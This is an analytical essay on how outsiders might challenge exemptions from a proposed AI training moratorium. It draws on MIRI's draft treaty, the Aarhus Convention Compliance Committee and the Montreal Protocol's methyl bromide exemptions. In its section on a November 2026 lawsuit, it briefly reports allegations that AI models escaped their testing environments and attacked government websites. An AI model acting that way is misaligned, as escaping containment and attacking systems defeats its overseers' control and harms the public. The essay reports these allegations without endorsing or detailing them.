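# Complaints by NGOs, researchers and rival firms against exemptions from an AI moratorium

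## Exemptions under an AI moratorium and who could contest them

An AI moratorium is an agreed temporary ban on AI training or research above a set limit. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal settings until it performs well. The most capable systems, known in the industry as frontier models, have come from the largest training runs. Supporters of a moratorium want governments to stop those runs until researchers know how to keep very capable AI under control. No such moratorium is in force, but one has been proposed in draft treaties, in public appeals and, since November 2026, in a lawsuit.

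An AI moratorium would have exemptions, which are decisions to let a named activity go ahead although the ban would otherwise cover it. The deciding body is the authority that grants or refuses an exemption. An outsider is anyone who is neither the applicant nor a state party to the agreement, such as a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a university researcher, a rival firm or a member of the public. The fullest draft of a moratorium describes in some detail who would grant exemptions but gives outsiders almost no way to object to one.

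### The ban in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published it in November 2025. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they expect the halt could last decades. They write that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

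The limit counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training, and operations are comparatively easy to measure. Article IV sorts training runs into bands:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states ban training altogether. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much.
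- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs advance reporting and approval.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without oversight. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach that line in roughly a week.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist.

Approval in the middle band is demanding. The state where the run takes place hands over the training code, gives supervised access to the data and estimates the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and from China, physically present at the facility, must then both approve in writing, and either may refuse or require changes. (The commentary on Article IV still describes this band as one of "reporting but not approval"; the article itself requires approval.)

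The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, sets technical rules and monitors training runs day to day. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, oversees it. The Council decides by consensus and can appoint and recall the Director-General. Each Council member can veto the technical body's actions.

### Why the ban needs exemptions

A count of operations is a crude measure of danger. A model that only reads medical scans might exceed the computing limit without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. A ban without exceptions would also hamper the work it is supposed to allow time for. Scher and colleagues say one possible condition for lifting the halt is a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, that is, of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Some of that research may need large training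 runs. Governments will also find a halt easier to accept if they keep some of the benefits of AI, and the draft is an admitted compromise between what would work best and what states might sign.

Under Article IV(4), the technical body may authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. An exemption can either let a run exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight or give a run in the middle band a presumption of approval. The article does not specify how that presumption would bind two inspectors who may each refuse approval.

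The exemption clause can lift the central prohibition, and its only test is the Director-General's judgement that the activity is safe. The article contains no further criteria, no expiry date, and no duty to announce an exemption or give reasons for it. Some of these details may be missing because Scher and colleagues leave much to annexes that negotiators would write later.

The safeguard they do provide is the veto. If the Director-General exempts a project that Washington or Beijing thinks is dangerous, either government can block it alone. This is a real check, because each has good reason to scrutinise anything that might give the other an advantage. But it is weaker than the rule for amending the agreement, which requires both Council members to agree, whereas an exemption requires only that neither objects. The check also depends on the two governments remaining rivals over exemptions.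 If each has a favoured company with an application pending, each has a reason to let the other's through.

### One exemption, and the terms for disputing it

Suppose a company wants to train a medical model on patient records, scans and all the biomedical literature, using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Its government supports the project, the Director-General judges it safe, neither power uses its veto, and the company starts work.

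A complaint is a formal filing in which an outsider asks the deciding body to refuse, review or withdraw an exemption. For example, three outsiders might each ask it to withdraw an exemption for a medical model. A patients' organisation thinks the officials never considered how the model could be misused. A university researcher suspects that a model with so much knowledge of biology and chemistry will be able to reason about much besides medicine. A rival firm, whose own application failed the month before, believes that it lost to a weaker case.

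Standing determines whether the deciding body must accept a complaint from a particular person or organisation. A narrow rule might give standing to the rival firm, which has lost money, but not to the researcher, who has lost nothing. A broad rule might give it to the NGO, the researcher, the rival and anyone else who wished to complain. Officials then screen the complaints and reject those that fail the entry conditions, for example because they arrived late or contain no evidence. Officials do not consider at this stage whether the model is dangerous. That question belongs to the merits, or substance, of the complaint, which here depend on whether the Director-General was wrong to believe that the model would stay within medicine.

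A deciding body or complaint channel is captured when it serves a private interest instead of its public purpose. The Director-General's staff might come to see the company's applications from its point of view because they rely on it for technical knowledge or hope to work there later. The rival can capture the complaint channel by filing repeated objections that it knows are weak, because every month of review keeps a competitor's product off the market.

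### What outsiders could do under the draft

Objectors would first have to learn that an exemption exists, and the draft does little to ensure that they do. Under Article IV, the technical body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Article XIII allows the body to test models that developers have trained within the limits, but it can give the public detailed information only if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, a condition that an ordinary doubt about a medical model would be unlikely to meet.

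Article VIII, on research, gives outsiders the most scope to intervene. It restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A division of the technical body sorts such work into "Controlled" research, which it monitors, and "Banned" research. Researchers and organisations may ask the division where the boundaries lie, and answering them is one of its listed responsibilities. They may also ask it to move a boundary. An NGO could ask for a stricter one, since nothing limits these requests to loosening the rules.

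The researcher in the example could use this to ask whether the company's training method counts as restricted research, and a yes would embarrass the project. But the article concerns categories of research, and the company holds its exemption under a different article. The company could also point to the second paragraph of Article VIII, under which states permit and encourage research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics. The draft also sets no deadline for the division's answer and provides no appeal against it.

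Article X provides confidential channels for people who report wrongdoing, and they can remain anonymous if they wish. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials, researchers and anyone else with material information. States must prevent retaliation against them, offer them and their families asylum, and treat any contract that would silence them as void. Their reports must contain credible information about a past or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

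A training run with a valid exemption is not a violation, which limits what people can report through the channel. An engineer who knew that the company had falsified its declarations could report that, because the article lists falsification by name. The patients' organisation, which has no inside knowledge and only thinks the decision unwise, has nothing to report. Even the engineer has no right to a decision, and the authorities choose how to act on her information. They may send inspectors to a suspected site at short notice, but this kind of challenge inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

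Article XI governs disputes and gives outsiders no role. "Any Party" may raise a concern about how another state is carrying out the agreement. That state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify within five days, which is remarkably fast for a treaty. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can take it up and may even demand that a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. An NGO could benefit from these deadlines only by persuading a government to adopt its complaint. That government would then bring the complaint to the Council, whose members had already had the chance to veto the exemption and had let it pass.

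Applicants have hardly more recourse than outsiders. Under the draft, states rather than companies report training runs to the technical body, and a firm refused by an inspector also has no appeal. Scher and colleagues designed an arms-control agreement, in which governments monitor each other. Most of its precedents come from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, where outsiders normally have no role. But an exemption for a commercial medical model looks much more like a licence than a missile declaration, and licensing systems often allow third parties to be heard.

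### Earlier and later drafts

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread the power more widely. It appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The draft's Executive Council had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. An exemption needed a two-thirds vote, which meant ten governments in favour if every member voted. No single power could block an exemption, but an exemption also could not pass just because nobody objected.

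In the middle band, by contrast, if the agency did not respond to a report within 30 days, the same draft counted its silence as approval. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked, and states could appeal to its head or to the Council against excessive delay. The only appeal that If Anyone Builds It attached to these decisions therefore helped those who wanted to train sooner. Nobody could appeal on the ground that the agency had approved a run too readily, and other states would seldom have known enough to try, since the agency was to keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation.

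The later texts keep the bilateral design. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same thresholds and the approval by both countries' inspectors, and still allows specialised runs "for narrow safety or medical purposes". The July 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) again proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with FLOP limits on training.

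In 2023, before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty around a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. They left the enforcing agency to later negotiations and proposed protections for whistleblowers. In both drafts, individuals outside government appear as sources of information.

### Outsiders who already want a say

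In September 2026 more than 60 organisations called for a global moratorium. On 12 November, without waiting for a treaty, four American nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX. In *Just the Docs*, a feature of the legal website Just Security, Nagle (2026) describes their aim as a freeze on frontier AI development. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want the judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models.

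The nonprofit groups suing AI developers have no AI regulator's decision to challenge, so they rely on other law. According to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the suit is based on California's rules against unfair business practices and accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, a harm to public health and enjoyment. The complaint quotes the companies' own leaders on the risk of catastrophe and describes incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites. Its central allegation, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, is that the defendants know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

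These are allegations, and the suit's prospects are uncertain. If the plaintiffs won everything they ask for, the order would work like a moratorium on five companies. A judge would take the place of a deciding body, and there would be no exemption for medical models or safety tests. Public authorities have made similar requests. In September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. In October eight states sued OpenAI, seeking, among other things, an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values, as the Hindustan Times also reported.

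Groups that will sue to obtain a ban will probably also scrutinize exemptions from it. Should an NGO, a researcher or a rival firm be able to force the deciding body to review an exemption, and if so, which of them and on what conditions? Outside challengers might catch an error that two governments had missed or agreed to overlook, but competitors could use the same right to cause delay, and a small technical body could receive more filings than it can read.

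## The Aarhus Convention committee: complaints from any member of the public

The Aarhus Convention lets almost anyone outside government start a formal review of a state's conduct. European and Central Asian governments adopted it in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998, and it now has 48 parties, including the European Union. It gives the public three rights in environmental matters: to obtain information that authorities hold, to take part in decisions, and to go to court when an authority breaks the law. People who think a government has denied them one of these rights can complain to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, a panel of nine independent experts. Filing is free, as Martins (2026) notes in *Aarhus Convention*, an article for the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of NGOs.

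The Committee examines whether a state respected the public's rights when it took a decision, such as permitting a mine, a wind farm or a nuclear reactor. It does not issue or cancel permits itself. An equivalent panel for an AI moratorium would examine whether the deciding body had published an exemption, heard objectors in time and given reasons, but would not rule on whether the model was dangerous.

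### Who sits on the Committee

Article 15 of the Convention, which Clément, the Committee's vice-chair, quotes in his slides *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, required "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" arrangements for reviewing compliance. It let the parties choose whether those arrangements would cover complaints from the public, which the Convention calls communications. The parties chose to include them at their first meeting, in Lucca, Italy, in October 2002. The rules they adopted there appear in *Decision I/7* (2004) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which runs the Convention's secretariat.

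The Committee began with eight members and now has nine. They are unpaid and do not represent their countries, and no two may share a nationality. Governments and environmental NGOs can both nominate candidates, so the groups that file many of the complaints have some influence over who hears them. The governments then elect the members by consensus or, failing that, by secret ballot.

The Committee members' independence matters because any government with a vote may have to answer a complaint. According to the legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, the Committee has always understood "personal capacity" to exclude serving officials of a government's executive branch. One member, Eva Kruzikova, resigned when she took a permanent government post.

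In November 2025 the European Commission tested that practice by nominating a member of its own Legal Service. EU staff rules oblige officials to act solely in the Union's interest. Norway, Switzerland and the Committee's Chair objected, as the Council of the EU recorded in *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025). The Commission replied that it was unlike a national government, because its task is to guard EU law independently. The Chair threatened to resign, Langrand (2025) reported in *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention*. The Commission then accepted a compromise candidate.

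Decision I/7 contains no express ban on serving officials. The objection succeeded because the Chair was prepared to leave and two governments outside the EU backed the existing practice. The rules for a similar panel on AI exemptions could include an express ban and so rely less on the chair's courage.

### From complaint to finding

Decision I/7 opens the procedure to "one or more members of the public". The Convention defines the public as natural or legal persons and their associations, so companies can complain as well as NGOs. Complainants don't have to show that the decision they are challenging harmed them, and the rules set no deadline for filing. When a state joined, it could refuse to accept complaints from the public for up to four years.

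Clément describes the complainants as citizens and NGOs and does not count companies separately, so his figures cannot show how often businesses file. A firm would have little reason to use the procedure against a competitor, because the competitor's permit stays valid whatever the Committee finds, and a finding takes years.

A complaint must be in writing, with supporting evidence, and goes to the secretariat. The Committee then screens it and must consider it unless it is anonymous, abuses the right to complain, is manifestly unreasonable, or is incompatible with Decision I/7 or the Convention. The text doesn't define "abuse" or "manifestly unreasonable", so the Committee can judge bad-faith filings case by case. Although complaints can't be anonymous, people who fear punishment or harassment can ask the Committee to keep their names secret, even from the government they are complaining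 about.

Under Decision I/7, the Committee "should" also consider whether the complainant could have gone to a court or appeal body at home, unless that remedy would take unreasonably long or obviously offer no effective redress. In practice, this comes close to a condition for having a complaint heard. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020), a study of the Committee's effect on national law, describes it as a requirement to exhaust domestic remedies, with similar exceptions.

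The secretariat forwards an admissible complaint to the government, which has up to five months to reply. The Committee can request more information, consult experts and hold a hearing at which both sides speak, but it can gather evidence inside a country only with that government's consent. Most of the file is public. The Committee drafts its findings without either side taking part, then sends both the draft for comment before adopting the final version.

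What happens after the Committee makes its findings depends on the governments. Until the parties have met, the Committee can make recommendations only if the state concerned agrees. Its report then goes to the Meeting of the Parties, which takes place every four years. The Meeting can endorse the findings, ask the state for a plan with dates, declare it non-compliant, issue a caution or suspend its special rights under the Convention. It cannot fine anyone, and no step in the procedure stops or annuls the permit that prompted the complaint.

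### Ten complaints a year

By 17 October 2024 the Committee had received 210 communications from the public, according to Clément. Over the same two decades governments had made three submissions, a category that includes states' reports on their own failings. States therefore hardly ever complain about one another, and nearly all of the Committee's cases have come from the public. Under MIRI's draft treaty only states can raise a dispute, and the Aarhus record suggests that they would seldom do so.

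The 210 complaints amount to about ten a year since the procedure opened in October 2003. *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, by Bechtel (2025), a lawyer at the environmental law charity ClientEarth, reports that the Committee has made more than 90 findings, or between four and five a year. The Committee rejected or closed some of the remaining complaints and others are still waiting, but neither source gives separate figures.

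Ireland's figures give a partial view of how the Committee screens complaints. According to the Government of Ireland's *Consultation on the draft Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (ACCC) Plan of Action*, the Committee has accepted nine cases about Ireland since December 2013 and found two inadmissible. Members of the public brought all of them. Complainants can also lose on the merits. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* counted 13 cases in which the Committee found that a state had complied with Article 9, which covers access to courts.

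Schneider and Andrusevych's *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) is a rough guide to where the cases come from. It summarises 98 cases, of which 15 concern the United Kingdom, nine the EU (one of them shared with the UK) and six Spain. It covers cases that produced new legal interpretations, so the totals show which parties' cases have raised novel questions and may not match the number of filings.

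Waiting times have grown as the procedure has become better known. Bechtel wrote that the complaints the Committee was resolving in early 2025 dated from 2015 to 2017, a wait of roughly eight to ten years. Some cases move faster, such as a 2020 complaint about Spain's Almaraz nuclear plant, which led to findings in March 2025.

The Committee has little capacity to speed up. Its members meet in Geneva four times a year for four days, and online for another three or four days. In March 2025 two full-time staff assisted them. By June 2026 the secretariat was about to dismiss a junior lawyer for lack of money, which would leave the Committee with part of one person's time, according to *Call for action to address critical funding needed* (2026), a letter from ClientEarth and several dozen other NGOs. 28 parties had not yet paid their voluntary contributions for 2026.

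Martins believes that governments unhappy with the Committee's findings are deliberately starving it of money. The letter she and other campaigners might cite is weaker evidence than it first appears, because seven of the parties it lists as non-payers for 2026, including Albania, Georgia, Luxembourg and the EU, are also on its list of the best contributors for 2025. Late payment therefore explains part of the shortfall. Yet in November 2025 the parties chose to keep contributions voluntary, knowing that only about $20,000 was available for the following year. Whatever their motives, they left the Committee unable to keep up with the ten new complaints it handles each year.

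That is a warning for a body deciding on AI exemptions, which might receive ten complaints about a single exemption. Each Aarhus complaint gets a full legal examination with several rounds of written argument, and the rules offer few ways to resolve a reasonable but minor one quickly. However, the study of the Committee's effects mentions a summary procedure for complaints that raise legal questions the Committee has already answered.

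A complaint channel also cannot replace official monitoring. In a case about Ireland's renewable energy plan, the Committee held that the EU could not meet its duty to supervise member states by relying on complaints from the public. Schneider and Andrusevych list this among the Committee's general principles. The same reasoning would apply to a technical body that granted an exemption and then relied on NGOs to notice problems.

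### The Borssele nuclear plant

Greenpeace's complaint about the Borssele reactor shows the result of this procedure in one case. The Netherlands licensed the plant in 1973 for an indefinite period, but the safety report behind the licence assumed a working life of 40 years. Governments tried to close it by 2004 and then by 2013, but the operator successfully resisted in court. In July 2006 the operator agreed to close the plant by the end of 2033, and the government agreed not to introduce laws intended to close it earlier, or to pay compensation if it did. In 2010 an amendment to the Nuclear Energy Act set the 2033 date in law.

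The operator still needed permission to run the reactor beyond its 40-year design life, and it applied in September 2012. The ministry published a preliminary decision to approve the extension, gave the public six weeks to comment and held an information evening near the plant. It required no environmental impact assessment, on the ground that the decision merely updated a safety report. Greenpeace Netherlands objected, the ministry granted the extension in March 2013, and the country's highest administrative court rejected Greenpeace's appeal in February 2014. Greenpeace then turned to the Committee, whose *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2018) record each stage:

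| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Greenpeace files its complaint | 6 May 2014 |
| Committee finds it admissible, provisionally | about 1 July 2014 |
| Government receives the complaint | 3 September 2014 |
| Government replies | 3 February 2015 |
| Committee holds a hearing | October 2015 |
| Government sends its last comments after the hearing | 19 February 2016 |
| Committee asks further questions | 3 March 2017 |
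| Greenpeace comments on the answers | 11 April 2017 |
| Committee sends both sides draft findings | 25 May 2018 |
| Committee adopts its findings | 4 October 2018 |

The case took four years and five months. The government took the full five months it was allowed for its reply. The longest delays came later, from February 2016 to March 2017 and from April 2017 to May 2018, when neither side had anything to answer. Together they made up nearly half of the total.

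The government argued that it had not extended anything. It said the licence had no end date, the reactor's technical limits were unchanged, and the new safety report did not alter the reactor's effect on the environment. The Committee answered that how long a plant may run is itself an important operating condition. Without the 2013 decision the plant could not have operated beyond 2014. The Committee also thought it "inconceivable" that anyone could add 20 years to a nuclear plant's life without potentially significant environmental effects. The Convention's rules on public participation therefore applied.

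The government had consulted the public, so the outcome depended on whether it had done so early enough. Under the Convention, people must be able to comment while all options are still open. The Committee concluded that the 2006 agreement and the 2010 amendment had already settled the closing date. In 2013 the minister had repeatedly answered objections by pointing out that the law fixed the date at 2033. The government replied that the authorities could still refuse the extension if the plant proved unsafe, but the Committee held that a power to refuse on safety grounds alone did not leave all options open. The Committee found that the Netherlands had broken the Convention by never giving the public a proper say on the date.

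This part of the reasoning would apply quite directly to AI exemptions. A government might promise a company that it could train a medical model, sign an investment agreement based on that promise, and invite comments only when the formal application arrived. Objectors could then discuss the precautions, but it would be too late to influence the main decision.

The Committee recommended new rules so that the public could take part whenever an authority changed the duration of a nuclear activity, but it did not ask the Dutch government to reopen the licence. In August 2019 Marshall, the Committee's secretary, asked for a first progress report by October, and the government supplied one. A draft decision for the November 2025 meeting, which the Council of the EU reproduced in its *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States*, welcomed the steps the Netherlands had taken but said it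 had not yet met the recommendation. The draft asked for a new plan by July 2026 and progress reports in 2027 and 2028.

Greenpeace obtained a clear ruling but no change to the plant it had complained about. Its complaint helped to settle the law for other countries. ClientEarth's *New findings* (2019) reported that the Convention applied to lifetime extensions of major projects. The Committee's 2025 findings on Almaraz concerned the opportunities for people in Portugal to take part when Spain extended that plant's operation.

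### Whether states obey

Lawyers disagree about how far a finding binds the state concerned. Schneider and Andrusevych consider endorsed findings legally binding on all parties, and call this undisputed. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg think a finding is not directly binding, but that it represents the parties' agreed reading of the treaty once the Meeting of the Parties endorses it. Under general treaty law, courts and governments should then take that reading into account.

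Compliance is easier to measure. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* followed the Committee's rulings on access to courts between 2004 and 2012. States had made some progress towards compliance in fewer than 41% of the cases and none in 59%. The study attributes the difference mainly to how well a ruling fitted a country's circumstances, and only secondarily to the Committee's legal status. The cases are old, and access to courts is probably a hard test, since a government may have to change its rules of procedure to comply. Still, the figures are a useful check on the more favourable accounts.

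Bechtel credits the Committee's findings with several changes in the law. NGOs gained wider rights to challenge German authorities, the Czech Republic improved public participation in environmental assessments, and the United Kingdom limited what environmental claimants can be made to pay if they lose. Bechtel's employer files complaints itself and has reason to think well of the procedure, but the changes he cites are specific. The British success was only partial. In *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*, Day describes a complaint about the high cost of environmental litigation that was still running in late 2025.

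### The EU's resistance in 2017

The Committee has found against the EU itself. ClientEarth complained in 2008 that individuals and NGOs could hardly ever bring environmental cases before the EU's courts. In its main findings, published on 17 March 2017, the Committee held that the treaty rules on access to those courts, as the judges interpreted them, breached the Convention, according to the Council of the EU. The criteria under the Aarhus Regulation, which lets some NGOs ask an EU institution to review its own decision, were also in breach. In *Compliance Committee of the Aarhus Convention rules EU in breach* (2017), ClientEarth stressed that this internal review did not make up for the lack of access to a court.

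At that year's Meeting of the Parties, the EU would not accept the findings as they stood. It objected partly on the constitutional ground that its political institutions cannot instruct the EU's judges. The parties prefer to act by consensus, so they put the decision off until 2021.

Meanwhile, the Commission proposed an amendment to the Aarhus Regulation in October 2020, and in 2021, 13 years after the complaint, the EU adopted one that gave NGOs wider rights to challenge decisions of its institutions. The EU publicly resisted the finding while changing the law that the finding had criticised. It also delayed endorsement of a second adverse finding in 2021, on state aid decisions.

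The delay was possible because a state takes part in the meeting that endorses findings against it. The parties have overridden an objecting state once, in 2021, when Belarus opposed a decision about its own conduct and the parties called a vote. Belarus left the Convention the next year.

### The dispute of November 2025

At the next meeting, in Geneva, the proposals for delay went much further. The EU's draft position paper proposed that the parties endorse only findings they had received at least nine or twelve months earlier. This would have removed or postponed material on eight countries, including the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom wanted to postpone the findings against all countries until the next ordinary meeting, in 2029.

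There was some reason to allow more time, because the Committee had adopted a finding about the United Kingdom only the month before and governments needed to work out what it meant for their own lawmaking. The Committee found that the British government should have involved the public in preparing the bill that took the country out of EU law. The government had held no formal public consultation before introducing it. The government regarded the finding as interference with Parliament and spoke of "constitutional upheaval".

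Áine Ryall, the Committee's Chair, answered that the Committee had met every deadline the parties had set. Eleanor Sharpston, a member and a former Advocate General at the EU's highest court, added that governments could change the rules for future meetings but should not change them retrospectively. The EU backed down, and the parties postponed only the decision on the United Kingdom. They also agreed to review the compliance procedure before the next meeting.

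The United Kingdom also issued a statement reserving its position on any new interpretation of its obligations that might follow from the decisions about other countries. This suggests that it regarded endorsed findings as more than advice, since it would otherwise have had little need to issue the statement.

### "Not as weak as I anticipated"

Jonas Ebbesson, who chaired the Committee for ten years, concludes in *Ten years a chair* (*Journal of Environmental Law*, 2025) that it is "not as weak as I anticipated in 1998". He attributes this to its integrity, its fair procedure and its continuing dialogue with governments and complainants, and argues that endorsement gives its findings significant legal effect.

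Ebbesson led the Committee, and he judges it against what he expected from a treaty whose text did not even guarantee the public a hearing. By that standard he has a good case. States have changed laws after adverse findings, and in 2025 two of the most powerful parties tried hard to postpone some of these. The compliance figures are evidence against his view, as is the Borssele recommendation, which was still unfulfilled seven years after the Committee made it. Both views can be right if the Committee is good at establishing what the rules require and poor at correcting the particular decision someone complained about.

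Ebbesson's main worry is delay. He writes that the Committee, with so many cases and so few resources, has failed to provide the timely review that the Convention promises. A nuclear plant may run for 60 years, so even a late finding can influence the next licence. But a company could finish an exempted AI training run in well under the 17 months that Greenpeace waited for its hearing, and Decision I/7 gives the Committee no power to order a pause in the meantime.

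## Methyl bromide: an environmental group against exemptions from a treaty ban

The Montreal Protocol is the closest treaty precedent for an AI moratorium because it contains a ban with exceptions. The permits that people complain about to the Aarhus Committee are not exceptions to a treaty ban. Governments adopted the Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Its 198 parties must stop making and using a list of ozone-depleting chemicals by agreed dates.

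One of those chemicals is methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that growers inject into the soil before planting. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would end its production and consumption by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. Growers had few comparable substitutes, so the treaty permits whatever amount the parties jointly decide is necessary for "critical uses". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, challenged in court how the United States used this exemption.

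### The test for a critical use

In 1997 the parties set the test for a critical use in *Decision IX/6*. A use is critical only if the nominating government determines that going without methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption. The grower must also have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop.

Even for a critical use, new production is allowed only if users have taken every feasible step to reduce the amount they need and the resulting emissions. Existing stocks must also be insufficient, and the country must be making an appropriate effort to develop substitutes and get them approved.

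An expert panel checks all of these conditions except market disruption, which the nominating government judges for itself. The test is whether the use is needed, since every tonne that escapes does some damage. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, the Director-General asks whether a training run is safe, and an applicant need not show that the project requires that much computing or that a smaller model would fail.

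### From the farm to the Meeting of the Parties

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, described how the American exemption for 2005 came about. In May 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited applications, and its biologists and economists reviewed them and decided which to include in a single national request. In February 2003 the United States nominated 16 uses, which together needed about 10,000 tonnes. The court's account of this stage mentions only applicants and officials.

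The request then went to the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of specialists that reports through the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) explains how the committee works. Its 18 members must try to reach consensus. They can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or say that they cannot assess the request and ask for more information. They also compare each request with standard doses and can reduce it if, for example, the grower does not plan to cover the soil with gas-tight film.

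The committee questions the nominating government, and outsiders have no formal part in the exchange. They can influence it by publishing field trials of substitutes, which the committee cites. Committee members declare their interests every year. One declaration published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, is from a consultant who spent more than 30 years on projects to eliminate methyl bromide.

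The annual Meeting of the Parties decides on exemptions. Article 11 of the Protocol allows NGOs and industry bodies to attend as observers unless a third of the governments present object, but observers cannot vote. Industry and civil society were among the 619 participants in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Observers can lobby delegates but cannot require the meeting to reconsider an exemption.

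In November 2003 the governments deadlocked over the exemption requests for 2005 and called an extraordinary meeting. In March 2004 they granted the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could come from new production and imports and the rest from stocks. EPA proposed a rule to implement the exemption in August, accepted public comments, including NRDC's, and issued the final rule in December. American outsiders therefore had a formal right to be heard only after the governments had settled the tonnage. In the Borssele case, the Aarhus Committee ruled that a consultation held after the main decision came too late.

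A country facing an emergency can use up to 20 tonnes by notifying the Secretariat. Under *Decision IX/7*, the Secretariat and the expert panel assess the use afterwards.

### Tonnes requested and authorised

The amounts fell almost every year. The table gives the figures for developed countries from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, in tonnes:

| Year of use | Requested | Authorised | Authorised for the US | US share |
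|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 60% |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 8,082 | 60% |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 6,749 | 74% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 | 77% |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 4,262 | 81% |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 3,235 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 88% |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 994 | 79% |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 562 | 92% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 | 91% |
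| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 377 | 91% |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 | 87% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 | 0% |

A later meeting raised the American figure for 2005 above 8,942 tonnes. The US share grew as other countries stopped requesting exemptions. Switzerland's last exemption was for 2006, New Zealand's for 2007 and the EU's for 2008. The only request for 2025 came from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The parties granted it in *Decision XXXVI/8*, which also records Canada's commitment not to request an exemption for 2026. Developing countries had exemptions from 2015, starting at 333 tonnes and falling to 19 tonnes by 2023.

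Between 2005 and 2013 the parties authorised about 86% of the tonnage that developed countries requested. Most of the decline in authorised tonnage came from governments asking for less, rather than from cuts made in the review. Some governments may have asked for less because they expected the committee to refuse. Growers could also draw on old stocks, so a smaller request did not always mean that they had switched to a substitute.

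No country requested an exemption in 2026, and the Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the phase-out of these uses complete. But the ban has never covered fumigation for quarantine or before shipment, which still uses about 8,000 tonnes a year, more than all the developed countries' critical-use exemptions for 2008 combined. The United States is the only country that classifies the treatment of nursery soil as quarantine. In 2009 the committee reported that this treatment accounted for up to 1,476 tonnes of American use, while Canada had to justify a few tonnes for its strawberry plants every year.

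Exemptions for a whole category do not get the review that exemptions granted on application do. Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General could exempt all medical technology or a single company's medical model. If the exemption covered all medical technology, an outsider's right to contest individual decisions would be of little use.

### What NRDC challenged

NRDC asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn EPA's rule for 2005, arguing that EPA had ignored the conditions the treaty's parties had attached to the exemption. According to NRDC, EPA had authorised the maximum amount of new production without reducing it to account for all existing stocks, had let growers with no critical use buy from those stocks, and had not considered whether 8,942 tonnes was the least the country needed. EPA replied that it had kept within the agreed totals and that the other conditions were only recommendations.

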